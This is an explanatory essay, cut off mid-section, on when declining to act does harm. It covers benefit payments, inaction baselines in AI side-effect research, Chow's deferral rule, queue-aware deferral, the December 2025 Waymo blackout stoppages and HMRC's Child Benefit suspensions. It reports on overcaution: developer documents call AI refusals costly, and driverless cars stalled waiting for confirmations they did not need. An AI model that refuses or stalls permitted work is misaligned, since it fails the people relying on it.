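# Safe defaults when declining to act is itself harmful

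## What a default is, and when doing nothing does harm

A default is what a system does, or what it leaves in place, when it has no decision to act on. Software that helps to run benefits offices, hospitals and insurance schemes needs defaults because it meets cases it cannot settle, such as when two records conflict, a form lacks a page, or a symptom fits more than one illness. Designers usually tell the software to hold back then, by stopping, leaving the matter open or passing it to a member of staff. They consider this cautious, and it often is, but a person who depends on the service still needs rent money or treatment in the meantime, and having no decision can harm them more than a mistaken one.

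In an invented case, a man receives a monthly housing benefit. In June the agency's software compares his file with tax records and finds wages under his name from an employer he never mentioned. If the wages are his, he no longer qualifies, but they may belong to someone else with the same name. The software cannot determine which is true, so it does nothing.

Whether he is paid in July depends on how the agency set up the benefit years earlier, even though the software behaves the same way in each case. If the benefit runs until an official ends it, the payment continues, and the agency may be giving money to someone with no right to it. If every award expires after twelve months unless the agency renews it, and his expires in June, the payment stops. If the agency treats each renewal as a new application, his stays pending. He then has no money for now, though he may get arrears later,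 and he has no refusal to appeal against.

The software's declining to decide the man's case is an *abstention*. If the software also hands the case to a person, the abstention is a *deferral*. Flagging a file without assigning anyone to look at it is only an abstention. The *default state* is what happens to the man while there is no decision: his payment continues, his payment stops, or his application stays pending. An *adverse decision* refuses, reduces, suspends or ends a payment or service. If his award simply expired, he lost the same money as he would have under an adverse decision, although nobody made one.

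### Why stopping counts as safe

Engineers have good reasons to stop a machine when something goes wrong. A train's air brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, and engineers design railway signals to show red when a part fails. The danger comes from the train's motion, and a stopped train can usually wait. Engineers also know in advance what state a stopped machine will be in, but they can't list every way a running one might malfunction.

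This reasoning holds only when the danger comes from the machine's operation and nobody depends on what the machine supplies. A hospital ventilator fails the second condition because the patient needs it to breathe. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop until it has landed. Shutting down a nuclear reactor ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and something has to keep cooling it. An electric door lock can be "fail-safe", which means it opens when the power goes out, or "fail-secure", which means it stays shut. A fail-safe lock protects people from a fire and a fail-secure lock protects property from a thief, so someone has to decide which danger matters more at each door.

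Stopping a benefit payment is more like stopping a ventilator than stopping a train, because the stop itself can do harm. An agency can regard the stop as safe only if it counts overpayment as the danger and ignores the recipient's rent. The agency can't always undo the harm by paying the arrears later, because the recipient may already have lost his flat.

### Inaction as a baseline in AI research

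Researchers who study the side effects of AI have met the same difficulty in mathematical form. They want an agent, a program that chooses actions to earn a reward, to do its task without damaging things the reward leaves out. One approach is to subtract a penalty for impact, measured against a baseline. A common choice is the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise version compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing (a "no-op") at that same step.

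*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) combines this baseline with a measure of lost options. For each possible state, the measure compares how easily the agent could reach that state after its action with how easily it could have reached it from the baseline. The penalty is the sum of the losses in reachability across all states. An agent that smashes a vase is penalized because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, groups relative reachability with attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Measures in this group compare the actual state with a baseline state, so any flaw in the baseline also affects the measure.

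Doing nothing can be a bad baseline for measuring an agent's side effects. Suppose the agent is driving a car around a bend, and the no-op is to leave the steering wheel alone. The car would run off the road, so the crash is part of the baseline, and the agent receives no penalty for causing the same damage itself. *Penalizing side effects* recognises this problem and proposes a better baseline, such as following the road, but warns that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task.

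The housing benefit has the same structure. If the award expires in June, the no-op is to let the payments stop, so an agent under this kind of penalty could cut the man off without registering any impact. If the award ran until somebody ended it, the same act would register as a large impact. The counterpart of following the road is presumably to keep paying until someone decides, but that is a judgement about what the service is for, and it cannot be derived from the mathematics of reachability. The 2018 paper also suggests giving some states more weight than others. A designer could use that to protect the state in which the man is housed, but would still have to choose the weight.

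### What AI developers tell their models about refusing

For a chatbot, abstaining usually means refusing a request, and the leading developers no longer describe refusal as harmless. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. They consider the risk of too much caution no less real than the risk of harm. Refusing can directly harm people by failing them when they are looking for important resources. It can also indirectly harm Anthropic's reputation and weaken the case that safety and usefulness are compatible. They still think refusing is sometimes justified despite these harms.

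They also recommend imagining a thousand different people sending the same message, because the reply works more like a policy than a single choice. A benefits agency is in a similar position when it sets a confidence threshold for its software. People whose files the software can't tell apart get the same treatment, whatever their actual circumstances.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, has a stricter-sounding rule that the assistant should never refuse unless the "chain of command" requires it. The chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When the assistant cannot give a full answer, it should usually give what OpenAI calls a safe completion, which briefly explains what it cannot do and then offers as much permissible help as possible. This is meant to improve the default state, since a bare refusal leaves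 the user with nothing. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include some refusals specific to users under 18, but no change to the general rule.

Both companies still keep inaction as a last resort. OpenAI instructs a model to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking principles conflict, and requires agents to have a shutdown timer, after which they stop until someone confirms a new scope of work. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to comply if Anthropic orders it to pause. They argue that this "null action" is rarely harmful and that the power to order it is an important safety mechanism. This seems right for a model that answers questions, because a user whose chat breaks off is roughly where he was before. It is less obvious for an agent halfway through a payment run. OpenAI partly allows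 for this by saying that a model should prepare for a possible abrupt shutdown before it takes an irreversible step. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion essay from OpenAI, adds that models should balance limits on side effects against getting the task done.

These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and they leave the weighing to judgement. Since the 1950s, engineers have had a way to calculate the answer when it is either yes or no and a usable probability is available.

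### Chow's rule and the price of deferring

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. The machine may name the character in front of it, or it may reject the character, which is what Chow called abstaining. Let a correct reading cost 0, a wrong reading 1, and a rejection some amount *t*. If the machine's best guess has probability *m* of being right, guessing costs 1 − *m* on average. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever 1 − *m* is greater than *t*, or in other words when

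*m* < 1 − *t*.

If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error (*t* = 0.1), the machine should reject any case in which it is less than 90 per cent sure. When rejected cases go to a person, 1 − *t* is called the *deferral threshold*, the confidence below which the system defers. With only two possible answers, the better guess is always at least 50 per cent likely to be right, so the machine gains nothing by rejecting cases if a rejection is at least half as bad as an error.

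Chow's simplest version treats all errors alike, which will not do for benefits, where paying someone wrongly and refusing someone wrongly are very different mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the man in the example is eligible. Suppose a wrong payment costs 300, a wrong refusal 1,200 and a deferral 100. The units are units of harm, with hardship counted alongside money, and the figures are invented. Then:

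- approving costs 300 × (1 − *p*) on average, because it goes wrong only if he is ineligible;
- refusing costs 1,200 × *p*, because it goes wrong only if he is eligible;
- deferring costs 100, on the assumption that the official who gets the case decides it correctly.

Approving is better than deferring when 300 × (1 − *p*) is less than 100, or *p* is above 0.67. Refusing is better than deferring when 1,200 × *p* is less than 100, or *p* is below 0.083. Between those values the system should defer. At *p* = 0.5, for instance, the expected loss is 150 from approving and 600 from refusing, so deferring is worth the 100 lost to an official's time. At *p* = 0.9, the expected loss from approving is only 30, so deferring would waste 70.

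The system may approve at 67 per cent confidence that the man is eligible, but it needs about 92 per cent confidence that he is ineligible before it refuses. An agency that used a single rule, such as "defer below 90 per cent confidence", would send its staff many people whom the software should have paid. If both errors cost 300, the two thresholds would be equal and the calculation would reduce to Chow's rule with *t* equal to one third.

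If a deferral costs more than 240, the software should never defer. The hardest case it can face is *p* = 0.2, where approving and refusing each have an expected cost of 240, and even there it does better to decide for itself. It should approve everyone above *p* = 0.2. This means paying some people who are probably ineligible, which is justified because a wrong refusal costs four times as much as a wrong payment.

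The decision therefore depends heavily on the figure of 1,200, which no statistical method can produce. An agency that counted only its own budget would put the cost of a wrong refusal near zero, and by the same arithmetic it would refuse nearly everybody. The probabilities also need checking. When a system reports 0.67, it should be right about two times in three, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) warns that high confidence from a large language model does not guarantee a correct answer.

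### Who bears the cost of waiting

The harm from deferring depends on whether the man gets money while his case waits, which the flat figure of 100 leaves out. If he gets none, the wait harms him mainly if he is eligible, because otherwise he is only waiting for money he was never owed. The expected loss from deferring therefore rises with *p*. Suppose the official's time counts as a loss of 40 and a ten-week wait does 150 of harm to an eligible person. The *holding cost*, or harm per unit of waiting time, is then 15 a week, and the expected loss from deferring is 40 + 150*p*. If payment continues during the wait instead, the eligible lose nothing and the loss comes from money paid to the ineligible. If that loss is 60 over the same ten weeks, the expected loss from deferring is 40 + 60 × (1 − *p*).

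| Cost of deferring | Refuse below | Approve above |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 100 | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| No payment during the wait: 40 + 150*p* | 0.038 | 0.58 |
| Payment continues during the wait: 40 + 60 × (1 − *p*) | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Flat, anything over 240 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second and third rows have the same software, staff and length of wait. Only the default state differs, and it moves the point at which the software should approve from 0.58 to 0.83. An agency that keeps paying people while it checks can reasonably check far more of them. One that pays nothing during the wait should approve sooner and leave more of the likely refusals to its officials, since a person who is almost certainly ineligible is unlikely to suffer from the delay. If the wait doubles to twenty weeks with no payment, the approval point falls further, to 0.43. On this arithmetic, a deferral threshold chosen without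 considering what happens to people during the wait is probably wrong.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes a fixed model and assigns the same penalty to every rejection, so it doesn't account for the fact that the person who receives a case may be good at some kinds of case and bad at others. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this with an approach they called *learning to defer*. Training takes into account the human decision-maker's errors and biases, so that the model learns to hand over the cases where that person is likely to do better. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training method with stronger mathematical guarantees.

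Saketos and colleagues treat these two papers as the foundation of the field. Both train the predictor and the deferral rule together, while some later work leaves an existing model alone and learns only when to override it. All these methods learn from a fixed set of past cases with known answers and are judged by the quality of the resulting predictions. They usually treat the loss from deferring to a human as fixed, as though an official were always free to take the next case. Saketos and colleagues drop that assumption. Like Chow's rule, theirs defers whenever the expected loss from the machine's error exceeds the loss from deferring, but the loss from deferring depends on how many cases are already waiting.

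## How deferring to people creates a queue, and the San Francisco blackout

*Review capacity* is the number of deferred cases people can decide properly in a given time, and the *backlog* is the cases still waiting for a decision. Whoever sets a deferral threshold also determines how fast cases enter the backlog, and a small increase in that rate can make waits much longer.

### The arithmetic of waiting

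Suppose an agency's software receives 100 cases an hour and its officials can decide 12 an hour. The simplest mathematical model of a queue, known as M/M/1, treats the officials as a single server who takes one case at a time. Cases arrive at random around a steady average, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If the software defers *λ* cases an hour and the officials can decide *μ*, the mean time from deferral to decision, in hours, is

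1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

| Share of cases deferred | Share of time officials are busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 8% | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11% | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5% | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12% or more | 100% | No limit |

Going from 10 to 11 per cent gives the officials a tenth more work and doubles the wait. At 10 per cent they are idle for a sixth of the day. They need that slack to catch up after a busy spell, though a manager might take it for waste. At 12 per cent they have no slack. They can't use the idle time from a quiet hour in a busy one, so the backlog tends to grow even though the average workload matches their capacity.

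An agency can run slightly over its capacity for a long time before anyone is alarmed. If its officials can review 120 cases a day and the software defers 130, the backlog grows by only ten cases a day. After 250 working days it reaches 2,500, and a newly deferred case waits about 21 working days. If the agency then hired enough staff to review 140 a day, it would need another 250 working days to clear the backlog.

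The loss from deferring someone grows as the queue lengthens. In the housing benefit example, an official's time counted as a loss of 40, and each week without money did 15 of harm to an eligible person. At the start of the year, when nobody is waiting, deferring an eligible person causes a loss of 40. By the end of the year, the wait adds about 62 more. A threshold that was right in January is then too high, because the software keeps deferring people when paying them would carry a smaller expected loss.

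### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Saketos and colleagues work out what the threshold should be at each length of queue. They divide time into rounds. In each round a question may arrive, and a language model answers it with some level of confidence. The system then either accepts the answer or defers the question to a queue of human experts. The cost of the round is

*hB* + *rA* + *e*(1 − *A*)(1 − *Y*).

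Here *B* is the number of cases waiting when the round begins and *h* is the holding cost of each. *A* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it accepts, and *r* is the cost of a review. *Y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *e* is the cost of an error. Each round's cost is therefore the holding cost of every waiting case, plus the cost of a review if the system defers or of an error if it accepts a wrong answer. The total also includes the holding cost of clearing whatever remains in the queue after the last round.

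The next quantity is the *marginal cost of deferral*, *M*(*B*). This is the cost of the review plus the amount by which one more case in the queue raises the expected cost of everything afterwards. It covers the wait for the case itself and the delay to cases that arrive later. It also covers the chance that the queue will be full when a harder case comes along. If the model is right with probability *q* at the confidence level in question, accepting its answer has an expected cost of *e*(1 − *q*). The best policy is to defer only if

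*e*(1 − *q*) > *M*(*B*),

or in other words when *q* is below 1 − *M*(*B*)/*e*.

The last round is the easiest to calculate by hand, because no later cases can be delayed. Suppose the penalty is 20 for an error, 1 for a review and 1 for each round of waiting, and the experts have a 50 per cent chance of finishing a case in any round. The model is right 70 per cent of the time at this confidence level, so accepting its answer has an expected penalty of 20 × 0.3 = 6.

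If the queue is empty, the experts will need two rounds on average to finish the case. The current round adds no holding cost because the case was not waiting when the round began. Deferring therefore costs 2, with 1 for the other round and 1 for the review, and the system should defer. If four cases are already waiting, the new one is fifth in line and will need ten rounds on average, nine of which add a holding cost. Deferring then costs 10, and the system should accept the model's answer even though it is wrong three times in ten.

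| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring | Deferral threshold | Best action when the model is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.90 | Defer |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | Defer |
| 2 | 6 | 0.70 | Either (equal cost) |
| 3 | 8 | 0.60 | Accept |
| 4 | 10 | 0.50 | Accept |

The threshold is usually lower in earlier rounds, because a deferred case may also delay others. Saketos and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the final-round threshold for an empty queue.

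A public agency might find this rule hard to defend, because it minimises total cost without requiring that people in the same position be treated alike. The machine would decide an application made on a busy Friday, even if an official had decided an identical one on a quiet Tuesday.

### How much the queue matters in simulations

Saketos and colleagues tested the rule on simulated queues built from real model outputs. They used 8,792 school maths problems, 9,184 competition maths problems and 187,005 questions from medical examinations. Small language models from the Qwen family answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as the confidence level. The known correct answers stood in for the experts. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting. The queue held at most eight cases, and the experts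 finished one with probability 0.35 in each round.

They measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy given the model's accuracy at each confidence level from the start. On the medical questions, with the largest of the three models, their algorithm had a regret of about 100 after 100,000 rounds. A comparable algorithm that ignored the queue unless it was full had a regret of about 7,600. In eight of nine pairings of a model with a question set, the algorithms that ignored the queue did between 24 and 450 times worse than the best queue-aware version. In the ninth, the model was right about 95 per cent of the time, so it seldom deferred and the queue was nearly always empty. When the experts could answer every deferred question before the next one arrived, ignoring the queue made almost no difference.

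The rule doesn't remove the shortage of experts. In a separate simulation, the system gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time when the experts were certain to finish a case in each round. When their chance of finishing one was 0.2, it was right only 77 per cent of the time, yet the average queue stayed below one case because the system accepted more wrong answers. Accuracy also fell, from 91 to 81 per cent, when the holding cost rose from 0.005 to 0.5 a round and the share of questions deferred dropped from 50 to 23 per cent. An agency that adopted such a rule would report short waits, and the harm would show up in its error rate instead.

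### Learning only from the cases people see

The rule requires *q*, the model's true accuracy at each confidence level, and the confidence score is a poor substitute. When all 20 of the largest model's answers to a medical question agreed, it was still wrong 21 per cent of the time. The system has to learn *q* from the experts, but they review only the cases it defers, so it gets no feedback on whether the answers it accepts are right.

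This can trap a system that uses the plain average of past results. Suppose the experts happen to find the first three answers at some confidence level correct. The average is then 100 per cent, so the system stops deferring cases at that level. It gets no further verdicts, so it never corrects an estimate based on three lucky cases. In the simulations, a version of the algorithm that used plain averages sometimes did very well and sometimes failed badly. On the competition maths problems with one of the smaller models, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs. The runs that deferred least tended to do worst.

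Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap by using the lowest accuracy for the model at each confidence level that is still reasonably consistent with the results so far, starting from zero. Their algorithm therefore defers cases at an unfamiliar confidence level, when the queue allows, until the experts have confirmed enough of them. They prove that if the model's accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from having to learn it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the worst case, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and they show that no algorithm can do much better.

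A pessimistic algorithm uses a lot of review capacity. With a threshold of 50 per cent, immediate reviews and 200,000 rounds, their formula implies that experts must check about 1,150 cases at a confidence level where the model is 58 per cent accurate before the algorithm lets the model decide such cases. At 54 per cent accuracy, they must check about 4,600. An agency whose software has many confidence levels, or treats many kinds of claim separately, has to repeat this checking for each one. It could instead have officials check a random sample of the cases that the software decides, but that also takes their time.

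### Review queues for online posts

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied the same problem on social networks, where reviewers are scarce. They cite Facebook's figures from 2023 of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly use software that scores each post for harm and applies two fixed thresholds. It removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers.

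Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are, and that a middling score is not always the best reason for a review. Reviewing a post that scores as probably harmless, but belongs to a type in which a few posts are extremely harmful, may do more good than reviewing a borderline post where little is at stake. Their algorithm estimates the harm that the software's decision would do over the life of the post, and compares it with the congestion that another review would add, judged by how many posts of the same type are waiting. They prove that the algorithm's average loss, compared with a benchmark that allows for limited staff, grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in circulation. For a system that relies only on software or only on people, the loss can grow in proportion to that time.

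The default while a case waits for review is also different. In their model, the software decides at once whether a post stays up, and that decision stands unless a reviewer changes it. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a deferred question has no answer until an expert supplies one. A benefits agency could use either design.

Lykouris and Weng describe their learning method as optimistic about how much a review would help. This optimism leads their algorithm to send unfamiliar cases to people, as pessimism would. They found that this was not enough, because it doesn't account for what the software can learn about later posts from a reviewer's verdict. They therefore reserve one priority place in the queue for a post whose main value is the information it provides.

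### Assumptions that fail in public services

Both models treat reviewers as if they never make mistakes. Suppose the experts in the worked example get one case in ten wrong. This adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 to the cost of deferring, so the system should defer only when nobody is waiting. If they get one in five wrong, deferring is never better than accepting the model's answer, even though the model gets three in ten wrong.

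Reviewers may also make more mistakes when they are busy. In a 2009 study of hospital operations, Diwas Kc and Christian Terwiesch found that staff worked faster as their workload rose, but that long periods of overload slowed them down again and were associated with more deaths after heart and chest surgery. Officials checking doubtful files do different work, so the effect may not be the same size for them. If it runs in the same direction, a growing backlog makes each review slower and less reliable, which neither model accounts for.

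Saketos and colleagues also assume that harm grows in proportion to waiting time, so ten people who each wait a week count the same as one person who waits ten weeks. This is wrong for rent, because a tenant may get through three weeks without a payment and lose the flat in the eighth. An agency handling such payments has to watch its longest waits as well as its average. It may do better to take the people closest to eviction first, but the model provides no basis for doing so.

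When the queue in their model is full, the system must use the machine's answer. This keeps the backlog short, but an agency may not be allowed to do this. If the law lets only an official refuse a claim, any claim the software can't approve must join the queue, however long the queue is.

Finally, they assume that the difficulty of one case is independent of the difficulty of the next, so hard cases come in a run only by chance. In practice, one cause often makes many cases uncertain at once. A faulty batch of wage records, for instance, can cast doubt on thousands of claimants on the same morning. Lykouris and Weng come closer to this by letting arrivals and staffing vary over time.

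The officials in the earlier example can decide 12 cases an hour. Suppose the software defers five cases to them in each of nine hours and 55 in the tenth, when faulty records arrive. The average is ten an hour, for which the table above gives a wait of 30 minutes. But the bad hour leaves 43 cases undecided. The last of them waits more than three and a half hours, and the officials need about six hours to catch up. The average wait over all the cases is about an hour and a half, even if nothing else varies.

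### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, operated about 1,000 cars there. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), when a car's software is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who sends advice but doesn't take over the driving.

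Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the software deferred to a remote worker, asking for confirmation that it was safe to go. By default, the car stayed stopped until the worker replied, often in a traffic lane. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed account, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributed the stoppages to a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog.

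Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Some signals failed as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm requests began to rise far above their usual number, replies slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

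*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the harm to people outside the cars. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday, and believes the true number was higher because its staff were too busy to record everything.

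The city's records show a second queue. Emergency dispatchers who wanted a car moved had to ring a Waymo hotline. Their 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. That day they also received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual. Reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Stopping new trips did not clear the cars that were already stuck, just as an agency that stops deferring cases still has to work through its backlog.

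### Who or what was at fault

Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the phone links between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. The company has the data but also an interest in how people interpret it. Fortune quoted Philip Koopman, an independent expert on self-driving vehicle safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who reached a similar view. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

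It is debatable when the trouble began. City records show a Waymo car obstructing firefighters at about 2.20 pm, but Waymo dates the surge to 5 pm. Suspending the service at 2.20 pm would have removed taxis that were mostly working, on a day when train services were also cut back. Koopman's case is much stronger after 5 pm, because the delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crew both set out in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension.

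Waymo's usual staffing helps explain how this could happen. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number on duty during the blackout is not public. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars when they appeared at a city hearing on 2 March.

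Suppose, for illustration, that a request takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy people can then answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, 50 requests arrive a minute and the staff are busy about a third of the time. Now suppose 800 cars in one city each meet a dark signal every three minutes and ask for help each time. They alone would send 267 requests a minute. Six hours of this would raise the average over a 30-day month only from 50 to about 52 requests a minute, so a company that planned by its monthly average would miss the problem.

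The backlog in this example can't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It levels off when enough cars are stopped to reduce demand to what the staff can handle. With these figures, each car would wait at a signal for nearly five minutes for every three minutes of driving.

### The repair and the regulators

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and that it was adjusting them to its present scale. Its two main changes are an alert that warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that cars no longer need to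 contact remote staff when they meet dark lights in a regional outage.

In effect, Waymo lowers the deferral threshold when it expects a surge, much as Saketos and colleagues recommend, although people rather than an algorithm decide when. The change looks sensible for dark signals, given that the cars crossed thousands of them and nearly all the stopped cars later drove on. It does remove a check on a manoeuvre in which a mistake could kill someone, though that check was never perfect. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often remote staff step in, so nobody outside the companies can work out how close the staff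 are to capacity.

Other critics want more staff in reserve. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that the federal government should make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Reserve staff would be idle most of the time, so a company has little reason to pay for them unless a regulator requires them. Unlike a special rule for blackouts, they would also help with surges nobody predicted.

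On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules that address part of this problem. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report vehicles that become immobilised. The department may also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. Some of the rules take effect in stages. The 30-second limit deals with the hotline queue, and it applies on the worst day as well as the average one. The announcement mentions no similar limit on how long a car may wait for its company's remote staff, and the standards it describes for those workers cover only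 qualifications, permits and training.

The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in January 2026 about the blackout, and the city urged the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Waymo replied that the blackout raised no issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published on 4 September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on the blackout.

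Waymo's cars have since got stuck in groups for other reasons. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 of them blocked a car park for hours at the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that others stopped in traffic lanes after the show. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company paused its service again on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Neither report attributes the problems to a shortage of remote staff. But crowds and floods, like power cuts, cause the same problem for many cars at once, and an instruction about dark traffic lights doesn't help with crowds or floods.

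## Stopping payment first or asking first: British child benefit, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Waymo, which could not choose when the traffic lights failed, an agency that searches its own records for wrong payments can decide how many people to question each week and whether to keep paying them in the meantime. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began questioning a large number of parents who, according to travel records, might have left the country. It stopped their Child Benefit before asking them, and most turned out to be entitled to it.

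Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and covers 11.7 million children. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but they don't have to confirm their eligibility again until the child is 16. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving the benefit for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of how HMRC tried to find such families.

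### How the checks worked

HMRC sent claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which holds records of international travel. The Home Office sent back the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. Its data came mainly from passenger information that airlines supply before departure, so it included people who booked a flight but never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

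HMRC then removed cases that were not worth pursuing, such as claimants who had died or public servants posted abroad. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff also searched the payroll records that employers send to HMRC, and dropped anyone who still seemed to have a job in the UK. For everyone left, HMRC opened an enquiry, suspended the payment immediately and sent a letter giving the claimant a month to prove UK residence. The proof could include return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a doctor's summary. If the evidence was good enough, HMRC reinstated the payment and paid the arrears. If the claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the claim, though the claimant could then ask for a review and appeal.

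HMRC was right to treat the match as uncertain and defer the cases to its staff. But it stopped payments by default while the cases were pending, and a suspension is itself an adverse decision. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff made each suspension by hand. Manual suspension gave claimants little protection, because staff acted before hearing from them and, in the 2025 rollout, before anyone had looked at the payroll records.

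### What changed after the pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that only 15 investigators worked on it. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 12 per cent of them after the payroll check and another 2 per cent for other reasons, and opened 3,656 enquiries. The claimant was ineligible in 61 per cent of these, compared with about half of HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and that a full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent.

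At a workshop in May 2025 to plan the expansion, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process. HMRC had meant to use experienced staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them, because it involves telling a current British job from, for example, an occupational pension or work for an international employer. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, described the change to MPs as an attempt to streamline the process, and accepted in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that it had been the wrong judgement.

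The Home Office's search for absences also expanded from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. A longer search period finds more people who went away and came back, and can include parents whose child was born after the absence.

HMRC also lengthened the form from 14 questions to 73 for people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries. It wanted more information about claimants who might be eligible under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the longer form to all these travellers and never tested that form. HMRC believes most of the people it questioned received the longer form, though it could not say how many.

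The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* includes a case that illustrates two of these changes. Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow. In October 2025 HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit. A search limited to the previous 12 months would not have picked up the 2023 trip, and a payroll check would probably have found his job at Tesco.

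A cross-government board that reviews data sharing had recommended the wider rollout based on the pilot, which included the early payroll check. By the time of the final approval in July 2025, HMRC had already decided to drop that check, but it did not tell the board and no rule required it to.

### Opening cases faster than closing them

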